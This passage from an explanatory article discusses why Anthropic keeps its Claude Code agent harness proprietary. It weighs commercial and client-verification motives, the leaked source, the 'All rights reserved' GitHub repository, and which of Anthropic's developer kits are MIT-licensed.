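The argument against opening the source is commercial. In June a Hacker News commenter said that asking companies to open such tools was "a charity, not a business model." When someone brought up Internet Explorer, which Microsoft gave away, the commenter replied that Microsoft did so to make Windows more valuable. But a coding agent can work the same way. Anthropic earns money when people use Claude, so a free and open harness could increase that use. OpenAI seems to be counting on the same effect for its own products.

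eWeek inferred from the two companies' choices that they disagree about what protects them from competition. A company that opens its harness expects to win through its models, its speed and its reach, while one that keeps the harness closed implies that the harness itself is precious. This may read too much into Anthropic's choice, since most companies keep commercial software closed without giving it much thought.

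The subscription rules suggest a more practical motive. Anthropic wants its servers to detect whether a request comes from the real Claude Code, and that is harder if anyone can read and copy the code that identifies it. OpenAI has less of this problem because it lets some outside tools use its subscriptions. Even so, Anthropic could publish most of the program while withholding the identity check and its defences against copying. eWeek notes that OpenAI opens only selected parts of its harness.

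Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly why it keeps Claude Code closed. Shihipar's comments about instability concern outside tools that use Claude subscriptions and don't explain why customers can't read the program they run. The closest thing to a statement in the program itself is a joke in the compressed file, which Hacker News user ryanthedev noted in early March in *Claude Code Open Source?*: "Want to see the unminified source? We're hiring!"

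### What Anthropic has opened since

The leak did not lead Anthropic to open-source Claude Code. According to *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, a guide from a software vendor, the program was still proprietary in July, and there has been no sign of an open-source release since.

The public GitHub repository confuses people about whether Claude Code is open source. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Claude Code Source on GitHub* says the repository contains the full codebase, but bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) found only a "plugin shell" of 279 files there at the time of the leak. If the source had already been public, the leak would hardly have been news. AI Productivity correctly reports that the licence reads "All rights reserved". Code under those terms is not open source, even if everyone can read it, because nobody else has permission to change and redistribute it.

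Anthropic does publish other software under open licences. The vendor's guide lists its Python and TypeScript kits for connecting programs to Claude, which anyone may reuse under the MIT licence. The Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same foundation as Claude Code, is proprietary. The division makes commercial sense, because the open kits help other companies build products on Claude and those companies pay Anthropic for each use, while the closed ones contain the harness that Anthropic relies on to compete.

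When a GitHub user asked for documentation on open-source licensing for Claude Code, Anthropic closed the request as "not planned". It has been more generous with access to Claude. Maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 stars or a million monthly npm downloads can apply for six free months of its most expensive subscription.
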